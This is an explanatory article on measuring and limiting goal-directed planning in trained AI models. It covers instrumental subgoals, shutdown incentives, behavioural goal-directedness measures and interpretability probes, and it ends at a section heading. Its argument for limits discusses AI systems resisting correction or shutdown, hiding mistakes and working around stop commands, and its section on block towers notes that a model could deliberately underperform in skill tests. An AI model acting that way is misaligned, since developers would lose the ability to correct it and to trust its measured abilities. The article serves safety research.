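# Detecting and limiting goal-directed planning in trained AI systems

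## What is goal-directed planning in a trained model, and why limit it?

Goal-directed planning means choosing actions for the sake of the later results a system predicts they will have. A chess program plans when it gives up a knight because it has calculated that the loss leads to checkmate six moves later. Programmers wrote that procedure into older chess programs by hand. The large language models behind today's chatbots are neural networks that get their abilities from training, an automatic process that adjusts billions of numbers inside the network until its outputs score well. Nobody writes the procedure that the trained network follows, so finding out whether it plans requires investigation.

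People who work on AI safety care whether a trained model plans towards goals because a system that plans towards the wrong goal may have reason to evade its developers' corrections. Planning also makes a system useful for long tasks, so they usually try to measure and limit it rather than ban it.

### Basic terms

A *policy* is a system's mapping from its situation to its next action. For a language model, the situation is the text so far, and the action is the next piece of text or a command to other software. *Reward* is a number that scores what the system did, and *reinforcement learning* is training that adjusts the policy to raise total reward over time. The reward may arrive long after the action that led to it (in chess, only at the end of the game), so the training method has to assign credit to earlier actions.

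A trained policy can seem to plan far ahead even if it doesn't look far ahead when choosing an action. For example, a noughts-and-crosses program might store an estimate of its chance of winning from each position. After each move, it shifts the estimate for the earlier position slightly towards the estimate for the later one. After many games, it sets traps several moves deep for a careless opponent, yet during play it only compares the stored estimates for positions one move away.

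*Consequentialist planning* also requires the system to generate possible plans, predict their results, evaluate those results and act on the best plan. The name has nothing to do with the moral theory. Real systems mix these steps, since a good planner drops weak plans before it has finished predicting their results. The steps also require different skills. A chess robot that predicts better will beat its opponent on the board, while one that generates a wider range of plans might find a way to frighten its opponent into resigning.

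The *planning horizon* is how far ahead a result can be and still influence a model's present choice. It differs from the length of job that the model can finish. A model with a short planning horizon might still get through a day's work by taking one sensible step after another, each for its immediate result.

*Competence*, or capability, is what a model can achieve when it applies its abilities fully, and *propensity* is what it tends to do. A model that could plan a break-in to a computer network may never attempt one unasked, so testing whether it can plan one is little evidence of whether it will try. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) makes a related distinction, treating agency as a matter of degree that depends on intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, the range of actions open to the system. Without affordances, even a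 highly intelligent system cannot carry out its plans.

Plans can also differ in where they exist. Many language models write a *chain of thought*, reasoning text that comes before the answer and may contain a plan. *Latent planning* takes place in the network's internal activations without being written out. Bengio and colleagues similarly distinguish explicit planning, as in a chess program that searches a tree of moves, from implicit planning, as in a network that proposes a move immediately. Their implicit category is broader than latent planning, because an immediate move could come from an internal calculation of consequences or from memorized good moves.

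### Three programs in one maze

A small maze illustrates that last difference. From the entrance, a corridor runs two squares north to a junction. Two corridors lead from the junction to the exit. The short one runs three squares east, and the long one runs two squares north, three east and two south.

The memoriser follows a stored list of moves, one per step: north, north, east, east, east. The wall-follower keeps the wall on its right, so it turns right where it can, otherwise goes straight on, otherwise turns left, and turns round at a dead end. The searcher has a map and, before it moves, marks every square it could reach in one move, then in two, and so on until it has marked the exit. It then walks the shortest path it found. At the junction a right turn happens to lead east, so all three programs make the same five moves, and an observer would see no difference between them even after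 a thousand runs.

Now someone blocks the straight corridor with a wall just short of the exit and adds the wall to the searcher's map. The memoriser goes north, north, east, east, hits the wall and stops because its list of moves has run out. The wall-follower enters the same dead end, returns to the junction, follows the wall north and reaches the exit by the long route after thirteen moves. The searcher never enters the blocked corridor and reaches the exit after nine moves.

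Only the searcher went through the four steps of planning. But the wall-follower also reached the exit, without predicting anything, so success after a change is weak evidence of planning. The route taken is better evidence, though even the nine-move route doesn't prove planning, because a program with a stored list of moves for every possible position of the wall would take it too. The searcher also needs an accurate map, since with the old one it would have gone straight into the dead end.

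*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. This definition is narrower than goal-directedness. Because it depends on a system's internal structure, input-output behaviour cannot establish that the system is an optimizer. The paper gives the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in without searching through any options.

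Psychologists faced the same problem with animals. In experiments in the early 1980s, rats learned to press a lever for sugar pellets. The experimenters then made the pellets sickening to the rats, away from the lever. After that, rats that had made 100 rewarded presses in training pressed much less, although illness had never followed a press. Rats that had made 500 kept pressing about as much as before. The usual interpretation is that the longer training had turned pressing from an act done for its result into a habit.

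### Tools for looking inside

Researchers can read and alter every internal value in a network, which they can't do with a rat. The numbers a network computes while processing an input are its *activations*. Below, we briefly explain four techniques for studying them.

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read specific information from a network's activations. To look for a plan in a maze-walking network, they could record its activations at a junction and the square it occupied three moves later, then train the probe on some runs and test it on others. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the later square, but the network may not use that information. A powerful probe may also have computed the route itself from wall positions encoded in the activations.

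A *feature* is a direction or unit in the activations that researchers associate with one concept, such as "exit to the east". They usually choose the label by looking at the inputs that activate the feature strongly, so the label is an interpretation and can be too broad or wrong.

*Ablation* means removing part of a network. Researchers set a feature, a unit or a larger component to zero, or to its average value, and run the network again. If the network stops taking detours but still walks open corridors, the removed part contributed to the detours. If it can no longer walk at all, the researchers have learned little about planning.

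*Steering* changes a network's activations along a chosen direction to see or control the effect on its behaviour. If a maze's exit lies west, but the network walks east when its "exit to the east" feature is strengthened, that would be causal evidence that the feature guides its movement. However, changing the activations too much can put the network into a state it never reaches on its own, where its behaviour may have little to do with how it normally works.

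### How training could produce a planner

Reinforcement learning scores a model's actions regardless of how the model chose them. If internal search earns more reward than habit, training strengthens the parts of the network that do the searching, whether or not anyone intended that.

When would search earn more? Hubinger and colleagues offered a toy model, written before the present generation of systems. An environment has $N$ kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. Training has $P$ bits of optimisation to spend, where one bit halves the set of candidate policies. It can spend $f(x)$ of them on building a search procedure that contributes $x$ bits in every situation, and divide the remainder among the situations as ready-made habits. Each situation then receives

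$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

and training favours the $x$ that makes this sum largest. Some invented numbers show the effect. Let $P$ be 1,000 and let search cost ten bits for each bit it contributes, so that $f(x)=10x$. With 5 kinds of situation, habit alone gives each of them 200 bits, and search alone gives 100. With 50 kinds, habit gives 20 and search still gives 100. Varied environments favour planners.

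Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model makes questionable simplifications, and they describe pressures for and against search. Training tends to favour simple solutions, and a general path-finding procedure can be simpler to specify than every turn of one long maze, so search might appear even in a network trained on a single maze. However, ordinary training improves a network in small steps, and a partly formed search procedure may not improve performance. A penalty on computing time also favours stored habits over search.

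Language models can also learn to plan during *pretraining*, before any reinforcement learning, when they learn to predict the next word in an enormous body of mostly human text. Some of that text records people's plans, as in recipes, project proposals and accounts of battles. Predicting what a person will write next is easier with some representation of what they want and how they might get it. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a system able to reason about human optimisers could reuse the same mechanism for its own planning. Later reinforcement learning can then select and strengthen a pattern the model has already learned by imitation.

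Developers also build planners on purpose. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes "language agents", in which a user states an objective, the language model works out a plan, and surrounding software carries out the plan and feeds back the results. The whole system may plan further ahead than the network does when producing any single word.

### The argument for limits

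An *instrumental subgoal* is a goal pursued because it helps to reach another goal, such as getting a key to open a door. Some subgoals help with many different goals. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025), an overview of this literature, lists self-preservation, self-improvement, power-seeking and the protection of one's existing goals among them. A planner that must keep running to reach its goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, whatever that goal is. Developers who find that a model has the wrong goal need to interrupt and retrain it, so a capable planner with a wrong goal may resist correction, even without malice. This argument rests on several premises, which philosophers have recently examined closely.

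The argument first assumes that the system has goals and chooses means to them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, observes that many versions model AI agents as something like maximisers of expected utility, and that it may not be obvious that this fits. Tarsney adopts the assumption for his proofs but doubts the standard argument for it, which is that training weeds out agents that fall short of it. A network that works like the wall-follower has no goal that staying switched on would serve. The premise that a system has goals and chooses means to them is the one that methods for detecting planning could test.

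Another claim is that resources and continued operation serve most goals. Tarsney makes this precise by asking whether an agent whose goals were drawn at random, with no outcome favoured over another, would more likely than not pursue such a subgoal. He concludes that there is some truth to the claim for power, but he also proves that many pairs of options cannot be ranked by power without knowing what the agent wants. The claim is more predictive for agents with a real chance of absolute or near-absolute power. For shutdown in particular, *The Veto Variable* (2026) gives a shorter argument that needs no random draw. If a goal takes some period of operation to achieve, shutdown before that period ends lowers its achievement by definition. On the paper's own account, this establishes an incentive but does not predict what an agent will do, because the size of the incentive is left open.

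That concession matters because the argument also depends on agents pursuing what would help them. Thorstad compares this with money, which would serve many of his goals but does not lead him to rob a bank, because he values other things too. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) applies the same reasoning to shutdown and argues that self-preservation being useful for one goal does not show that an agent will resist, unless we know all its goals and their weights. The objection is sound against the claim that resistance follows from planning alone. It is less reassuring about a particular model, because nobody can yet inspect a trained network and determine its other goals or their weights.

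Another premise is that training can instil a wrong goal and that developers can miss it. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Placed among blue doors and red objects, it may navigate very competently to the red objects. Thorstad describes a trained agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, where keys were plentiful, collected keys and ignored the chests. He objects that such examples often depend on very simple systems. When he asked GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave the right moral reasons. This is evidence that the model understands morality, but only weak evidence of how it would act in the middle of a long task, because a good answer shows what a model can do more than what it tends to do. Incidents with more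 capable agents in 2026 are also relevant.

Thorstad argues that getting from resistance to catastrophe requires a last premise, that agents would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He finds no leading argument that establishes it. Bengio and colleagues think the danger is serious enough to justify precaution even though its probability is unknown. They accept that a weaker self-preserving system might settle for a mutually beneficial deal with people, but expect the deal to last only until the system no longer needs it. A developer can decide whether to watch a model for planning without settling this dispute. An agent that hides a mistake or works around a stop command to finish its job is already a problem, and the case for worrying about it needs much weaker premises.

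### What limits would cost

Suppose a company asks a model to move its records to a new database. The model has to reserve enough disk space first, copy the records before deleting the originals, and check the copy before switching users over. Each step makes sense only because of a later one. Getting disk space is an instrumental subgoal that involves acquiring a resource, and the model would fail at the job without it. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* argues, as its subtitle indicates, that such goals should be managed and that trying to eliminate them is a mistake.

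Commercial pressure also favours goal-directed planning. Tarsney notes that systems able to carry out complex plans by themselves can substitute for human labour, which gives them potentially enormous economic value. Bengio and colleagues, who want much less agency in AI, agree that competition between companies and between countries favours more of it. Their ways to reduce risk include a short planning horizon, narrow knowledge and a narrow range of actions. A system built to explain the world, without goals of its own, would not carry out the database migration by itself, but they argue that it could still deliver much of the scientific benefit.

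A useful limit therefore has to allow the planning about disk space and catch the evasion of a stop command, although both may come from the same planning ability. It also needs a measure of planning that does not simply rise whenever a model gets better at its work. Researchers still dispute whether planning is distinct from that general improvement.

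## Can behaviour show how goal-directed a model is?

Several groups have tried to measure goal-directedness from a system's behaviour, which can be recorded without access to its internals. Most start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of the different ways to predict what a thing will do. An observer who takes the *physical stance* works from the thing's construction and the laws of physics. An observer who takes the *intentional stance* treats it as a rational agent, assigns it beliefs and desires, and predicts that it will act on them. Dennett holds that we are justified in assigning a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour.

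Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) discuss three of Dennett's examples in *Agents and Devices*. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it falls along a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple descriptions. Their example of a game-playing computer is the policy network of AlphaGo, a Go program from 2016. A mechanical description of the network is mostly a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and fits its play.

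The policy network can play at a high level without searching ahead. So a system can have goals in Dennett's sense without consequentialist planning, and a high score on a measure based on his idea doesn't show whether the system plans.

### Agent or device?

Orseau and colleagues turned the choice of stance into a calculation. In their terms, a *device* maps inputs directly to outputs, and an *agent* has a goal and usually takes a best available step towards it. The observer starts with even odds between these descriptions and compares how well they predict the recorded actions:

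$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{actions})=\frac{M_{\text{agent}}}{M_{\text{agent}}+M_{\text{device}}}$$

Here $M_{\text{agent}}$ is the probability of the recorded actions, averaged over all the agents the observer considers, and $M_{\text{device}}$ is the same average over devices.

They tried this on a triangle moving through a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could react only to the cell in front of it and its own last move, and an agent headed for one balloon, with occasional mistakes. The device description fitted far better when the triangle ran in circles. It also fitted better when the triangle followed the walls, so the wall-follower in our maze would probably count as a device. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent.

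In another run, the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. The odds in favour of an agent were nearly 100,000 to 1, far higher than for the short, perfect run, because a long route that mostly leads to a distant balloon is hard to explain otherwise. The calculation therefore measures the observer's confidence that the system is an agent, not how strongly the system pursues its goal.

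The answer also depends on which kinds of agent the observer considers. In one run the triangle approached a balloon and then turned back towards a different one. An observer would call it an agent if they allowed for a change of goal, but a device if they considered only agents with a fixed goal. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) finds a similar dependence when an observer attributes beliefs. It is always permissible to attribute beliefs that update in a certain Bayesian way to a system with unbounded cognition, but not always to one with bounded cognition.

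### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to measure how goal-directed a system is. The measure is defined relative to a *utility function*, which gives every outcome a number for how good it is. A decision is goal-directed towards that utility function to the extent that we can predict the decision well by assuming the system is optimising the function.

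To get predictions from such a hypothesis, we need to know how an imperfect optimiser would behave. For every average utility that a system could reach, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random behaviour that reaches it. (*Entropy* is a measure of randomness, which gives the method its name, maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG.) This assumes nothing about the system beyond its goal and its level of success. The result is a family of predicted behaviours that runs from coin-flipping to perfect play. MEG takes the member of the family that best predicts the real system and records how much better it does than a uniform guess:

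$$\mathrm{MEG}_{U}(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_U}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D\mid s_D)-\log\frac{1}{n_D}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the observed policy and $\Pi_U$ is the family of predicted behaviours for utility $U$. The sum runs over decisions $D$, each with $n_D$ options and made with information $s_D$. The logarithms are natural.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at the left or the right end. The mouse can tell where the cheese is and moves towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1. The best predictor in the family also gives an 80% chance to the move towards the cheese, and its average log probability is $0.8\ln 0.8+0.2\ln 0.2=-0.50$. A predictor that gives each direction a 50% chance averages $\ln 0.5=-0.69$. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's MEG. A mouse that always moves towards the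 cheese has the maximum MEG, 0.69.

Now let the mouse become more reliable, so that it moves towards the cheese 95% of the time. The same calculation gives 0.495.

| Chance of moving to the cheese | MEG | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0% |
| 80% | 0.19 | 28% |
| 95% | 0.495 | 71% |
| 100% | 0.69 | 100% |

Nothing in this example tells us that the 95% mouse is keener on cheese. It may just have a better nose. MEG rises with skill, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use it to separate planning from competence. (A mouse that moves away from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, because the measure rewards predictability in either direction. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could attach a minus sign to such cases.)

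MEG also grows with the size of the task. Its upper bound is the sum of $\log n_D$ over all decisions, so the maximum is 6.9 for ten two-way decisions and 69 for a hundred. If the 80% mouse repeats its trial ten times, it scores 1.9, nearly three times the maximum for a single trial. Dividing MEG by its maximum would remove the effect of task size but not the effect of skill, as the last column of the table shows.

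#### Computing MEG step by step

For longer tasks, MacDermott and colleagues give an algorithm for *Markov decision processes*. In these models of a task, the agent picks an action in each state, and the state and action together determine the probability of each next state. The predicted behaviours differ only in the rationality parameter $\beta$. At $\beta=0$ the predicted agent picks actions at random, and as $\beta$ grows it favours better actions more strongly.

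1. Pick a $\beta$ and work out the value $Q$ of every action, going backwards from the last step. At the last step, $Q$ is simply the expected utility. At earlier steps it is the utility now plus a softened maximum over the next actions:

$$Q_t(d,s)=\mathbb{E}\left[U_t+\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{d'}e^{\beta Q_{t+1}(d',S_{t+1})}\ \middle|\ d,s\right]$$

2. Turn the values into predicted probabilities, with each action's probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$.
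3. Compare the average utility of the observed policy with that of the predicted one. Raise $\beta$ if the observed policy earns more, and lower it if it earns less.
4. Repeat until the averages match, then compute the score from the definition above.

For the 80% mouse, $\beta=0$ predicts an average utility of 0, but the actual average is 0.6. The algorithm therefore raises $\beta$ until the prediction is also 0.6, at $\beta=\ln 2$. Prediction accuracy has only one peak as $\beta$ varies, so the search can't get stuck on a lower one.

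When nobody knows what the system might be optimising, a neural network can represent the utility function, and the algorithm adjusts it along with $\beta$. That search can stop at a local optimum, so it gives only a lower bound on how goal-directed the system is.

In tests on a small windy grid beside a cliff, MEG fell towards zero as the researchers made more of the agent's moves random. It also fell when they kept the agent optimal but widened the target area, since success at an easier task is weaker evidence of deliberate optimisation. When the algorithm searched for the utility function, the score for the easier tasks stayed higher, because the agent always went to the nearest target squares and so looked strongly directed towards just those.

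#### What MEG can't separate

MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can affect a distant outcome only through some nearer state, its goal-directedness score must be at least as high for the nearer state as for the distant outcome. In their words, an agent directed towards next week "must also be goal-directed with respect to tomorrow". This helps detection because evidence of goal-directedness appears early. But we can't tell from a high score for tomorrow's state how far ahead the agent is planning, or whether that state is an instrumental subgoal or the final goal.

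The score also depends on which outcomes the observer chooses to measure. If the observer allows complicated enough utility functions, every policy that always acts the same way in the same situation is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions. Scoring a language model against the text it writes therefore wouldn't be very informative, they say. And if the observer doesn't measure the outcome the model's behaviour is directed towards, the score may be misleadingly low.

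Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, looked for a measure that is easier to compute. Their score compares two ways of producing a policy. The first invents a random reward function and solves for a near-optimal policy, and the second picks a policy at random. A policy's goal-directedness is its probability under the first method divided by its probability under the second. A variant compares policies produced from *sparse* rewards, which exist in only a few states and so should favour far-sighted policies, with those produced from ordinary rewards. They train a classifier to tell the resulting policies apart instead of calculating these probabilities. If the classifier gives a 90% chance that a policy came from a reward function, the score is $0.9/0.1=9$.

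In random ten-state worlds, policies with higher scores tended to reach more states and stay put less often. Xu and Rivera then fine-tuned copies of LLaMA-2-7B, an older language model from Meta, to predict either one random word-piece in each text or all of them. A classifier could separate the copies by their activations, even when they had trained on a different mathematics dataset. But predicting one word-piece is only loosely analogous to sparse reward, because a model can learn to do it without pursuing any distant result. The classifier may therefore have detected a training method rather than goal-directedness. The measure also doesn't solve the mouse's problem, since a near-optimal policy is by definition a skilled one.

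### Taking skill out of the score

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, address that problem directly. They define goal-directedness more narrowly than this reference does, as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities for a goal it has been given. They estimate what the model could achieve if it used its skills fully, and then check how much of that it achieves:

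$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\text{actual return}-\text{random return}}{\text{predicted return}-\text{random return}}$$

*Return* is total reward, such as the height of a tower. The random return is the return from random actions, and the predicted return is estimated by testing the model separately on each skill the task needs. A score of 1 means that the model did as well as those skills predict, and 0 means that it did no better than chance.

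Suppose random actions earn 12 points on some task, the model's separate skills predict 16, and it actually earns 15. Its score is $(15-12)/(16-12)=0.75$. For a later, more skilled version, the prediction rises to 18 and the model earns 16.5, so its score is again $(16.5-12)/(18-12)=0.75$. The later version does better but uses the same share of its skill, so this score stays the same, whereas MEG would normally have risen.

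#### The block towers

Everitt and colleagues tested language models in a simulated world of three to five blocks. In the information-gathering task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but each measurement had a random error of around 10%. In the cognitive-effort task, it was given the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible. In the plan-and-execute task, it also had to do the building, with a 20% chance that any action would go wrong and a 20% chance that an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia would appear. A fourth task combined all of these.

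To predict a model's return on the two-block tower, the researchers asked it only to estimate a block's height and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 towers. For each one, they added errors of the recorded size to the real heights, chose the two blocks that seemed tallest and noted their true combined height.

The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Newer systems have since replaced these models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, and most of the others fell clearly short on at least some tasks. Often this was because they took too few measurements. Every model measured the blocks fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements,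 and continued without taking them. The researchers found that the longer text of the larger task didn't explain the drop.

The scores also differed from plain performance. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were excellent at building a specified tower when that was their only task, but no better than other models at planning and building together, so they got lower scores. The models ranked in roughly the same order across the four tasks, and that order mostly matched how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

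#### When a model holds back

The calculation depends on an accurate estimate of skill. Everitt and colleagues assume that a small subtask needs less goal-directedness than a long task, so a model's performance on the subtask shows what it can do. Suppose the first model in our invented example could have reached 18 points, but carelessness in the skill tests lowered its predicted return to 16. Its true score is $(15-12)/(18-12)=0.5$, but the measured score is 0.75. A score above 1 would show that the estimate was wrong, but 0.75 looks normal. A model that deliberately held back in the skill tests could cause the same error.

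The score also depends on planning ability. A model that can't work out how the subtasks fit together will do badly on the full task however willing it is, and its low score will be mistaken for a lack of goal-directedness. The researchers read the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right approach, although three of the tasks needed an added hint before all of them recognised that their first arrangement might not be the best. On a harder task, though, a model that got better at combining its skills would score higher without becoming more willing. A model can also score 1 without any planning if its habits make full use of its skills.

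The measure covers only the goal given in the instructions. The argument for limits on planning is mostly about goals that nobody intended, and a model with such a goal might score high or low on building block towers. Everitt and colleagues also left out reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they act. They tried some, but these models often made up the environment's replies instead of waiting for them.

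### A reasoning model looks for the exit

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI. They compared the model's moves with shortest routes through a grid, rather than using the capability-conditioned score, and then looked for maps and plans in its activations.

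The model saw the entire grid as text and moved one square at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open floor to mazes with a single route between any two points. The share of moves that were on a shortest route fell from 100% on open grids to about 67% in the densest mazes. The researchers point out that this drop alone could reflect either weak skill or weak goal-directedness.

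Next, they kept the difficulty fixed and reflected each grid, rotated it by 90 degrees, flipped it along its diagonal or swapped the start and the goal. A model that had learned to favour moving right and down would do worse on some of these versions. They found no statistically significant difference in any of their measures, which suggests that the model was responding to the layout of the task. This result isn't evidence of search, because a good set of local habits might work just as well on a rotated grid.

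#### The useless key

The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run, so it could handle an instrumental subgoal.

In grids with the door removed but the key left in place, the key had no use. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its moves off the shortest route went towards the key. In another set of grids, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs. Its success rate was 71%, compared with 76% on the same grids without a key.

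The researchers suggest that the model may have learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games. If so, it might fetch the key in the locked-door grids partly because of that association and partly through means-end reasoning, and we can't tell from its perfect record with the door how much each contributes. Removing the door exposes the difference, much as making the rats' pellets sickening does.

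#### Maps and plans inside the model

Arghal and colleagues also trained probes on activations from just before and just after the model's written reasoning. One probe classified each square as the model's position, the goal, a wall or open floor. Using activations from before the reasoning, a small non-linear network was about 70% accurate overall and 76% at best. A linear probe reached only 39% in the same setting. The decoded maps often missed walls and tended to mark several neighbouring squares as the goal. Even on the largest grids, though, the best guesses for the model's position and the goal were less than two squares off on average.

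A blurred map might explain some bad moves, so the researchers compared the model's moves with the best moves on the decoded map. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the decoded map. They take this as evidence that many failures come from a poor picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. The comparison is useful because it judges the model against its own information. But with only four possible moves, some wrong moves would match a wrong map by luck. Overall, the real grid also accounted for the model's moves better than the single best decoded map did. Maps that allowed several possible positions for the model and the goal accounted for the moves better than the real grid, but allowing more positions also makes it easier for a move to count as right.

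After the reasoning, the accuracy of the map fell from 75% to 60%. Another probe, which had to predict the model's next ten moves all at once, got the next move right 42% of the time before reasoning and 66% after. But it predicted runs of five moves or more better before reasoning, when it got all of the first five moves right in 7% of cases. Random guessing would do so in about 0.1% of cases. That comparison is less impressive than it looks, because routes often go straight for several squares, so simply repeating one direction would do better than random guessing.

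The researchers think the model starts with a rough representation of the surroundings and the route, and that reasoning then concentrates its activations on the next step. A probe shows only that the activations contain the information. When the researchers copied activations from a changed grid into the model, its choice of move changed only if they copied them into every layer at once, and only at the text of the grid or just before the answer. Changing one layer at the positions where they had trained their probes had no effect. So they have not shown that the model uses the decoded maps and plans. Showing that would take causal tests like those other researchers have run on language models.

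### Is there anything objective to measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that better experiments can fix these measures. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, they use variations on the mouse example to argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a score only describes how well a formal model fits a system.

In one grid, there is no cheese, so a mouse wandering at random does as well as any other. In another, the cheese is a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. MEG gives every mouse in these grids a goal-directedness score of zero, which is reasonable: no action makes any difference to utility, so the family of predicted behaviours contains only choosing uniformly at random. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest possible score in the grid without cheese, so it doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal. That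 is true, but it only means that this grid is a bad test of what the mouse wants, and we can test the mouse in a grid with cheese instead.

Their point about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, the protein in it, or an end to its hunger, and each description fits the same run through the corridor. An experimenter can rule out some descriptions by swapping the cheese for a different food and seeing if the mouse still comes, but others always remain. A safety tester has the same trouble with a model that blocks access to its own settings. It might be protecting itself or following a security rule too strictly, and the tester has to vary the circumstances that would separate the two explanations. This is often enough in practice, because we don't need a complete description of a model's goal to find out if it will give way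 when an authorised person asks.

Adding a second mouse causes a different problem. If each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, the causal diagram behind MEG contains loops, and the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Treating the other mouse as part of the environment works as long as that mouse doesn't adapt. But many AI agents now work alongside people and other agents that do adapt, so the problem matters in practice.

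Rajcic and Søgaard don't think that examining a model's internals solves the problem either, since different internal mechanisms can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and used a classifier to predict from the raw weights which task a network had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is evidence against expecting one goal detector to work on every network, but it is weaker evidence against the probes in the GPT-OSS-20B study, which read activations during a task within a single model.

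They would rather watch how goal-directed behaviour, such as persistence, develops in realistic simulations with several agents. They also accept that existing measures can be useful if people state the assumptions behind them and use the measures in suitable settings. That seems right. If two laboratories agree on the task, the outcomes and the candidate goals, they should get the same MEG score, and it can help them predict what the system will do. But a different choice could have given a different score, so it would be a mistake to quote the score as a property of the model alone.

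### What a perfect record leaves open

Even with agreed definitions and unlimited data, behaviour can show only so much. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove some of these limits under generous assumptions in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They assume that the agent acts on an internal model of the world and always picks the action with the highest expected utility. They also assume that this model is correct about the effects of the agent's actions in the setting where we observe it, and that we know the agent's utility function.

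Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. The outcome also depends on the patient's blood pressure and on hidden factors such as fitness. We have watched the AI for as long as we like and know how often each treatment works. Now some patients start to take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at the better level. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that agree about everything we have observed but disagree about these patients. Working through their equations gives the following chances of a good outcome:

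| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Observed patients, under either model | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

An AI with the first model would choose treatment B for the new patients, and an AI with the second would choose A. We can't tell which model an AI has by watching it treat the old patients, however many it treats.

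The record does narrow the AI's possible preferences. On a scale from −1 (the strongest possible preference for A) to +1 (the strongest for B), its preference must lie between −0.4 and 0.8. In other cases the whole range is on one side of zero, so we can be sure that the AI won't take a particular action. For safety, ruling out the dangerous action may be enough. But if the AI learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not what, the range is the full −1 to 1 whatever the record contains.

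These theorems concern the agent's choices and beliefs when its goal is already known. If the goal is hidden, we can predict less from behaviour. For example, if the AI cares about its own idea of health, and this agrees with ours at least 90% of the time when our measure shows a good outcome, the guaranteed range widens to between −0.64 and 0.82. If we can't assume any link between its goal and ours, we can't infer anything from its behaviour about what it will do in the new setting. This is the situation with a trained model that has a wrong goal, where the developers know how they scored it in training but don't know what it learned to pursue.

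An observer can learn more by deliberately changing the environment and watching again, as in the grids with a useless key. Bellot and colleagues prove that correct predictions in several altered environments give tighter bounds than one environment alone, but testers can only try the changes they think of. The proofs still hold if the agent's model is wrong within known limits or the agent ignores small differences in utility, though the ranges become wider or the conclusions weaker. Knowing something about the structure of the agent's internal model also tightens the bounds, but that knowledge has to come from somewhere other than the agent's behaviour.

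## Do game-playing networks form plans internally?

Games and puzzles are the easiest places to look for a plan inside a network. Researchers know all the rules, so they can work out what each move leads to. Playing well often requires looking ahead, since a move that looks good at first can ruin the position later. Researchers can also easily check a suspected plan by comparing it with the moves the network goes on to make.

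The most detailed evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one push into the wrong corner can make the level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a Sokoban-playing network called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC).

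The DRC's activations are laid out like the board. Each of its three layers holds 32 numbers for every square and carries them over from one move to the next. Before each move, the network runs through its layers three times, and each run is called a *tick*. Reinforcement learning rewarded it for putting boxes on targets and for finishing a level, with a small penalty for every step. It had no built-in search procedure and no built-in world model, which would predict how the board would look after a move. After training, it solved 97.3% of new levels.

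Good habits might explain that success rate, so Bush and colleagues looked inside the network for the steps of consequentialist planning.

### Reading the planned moves

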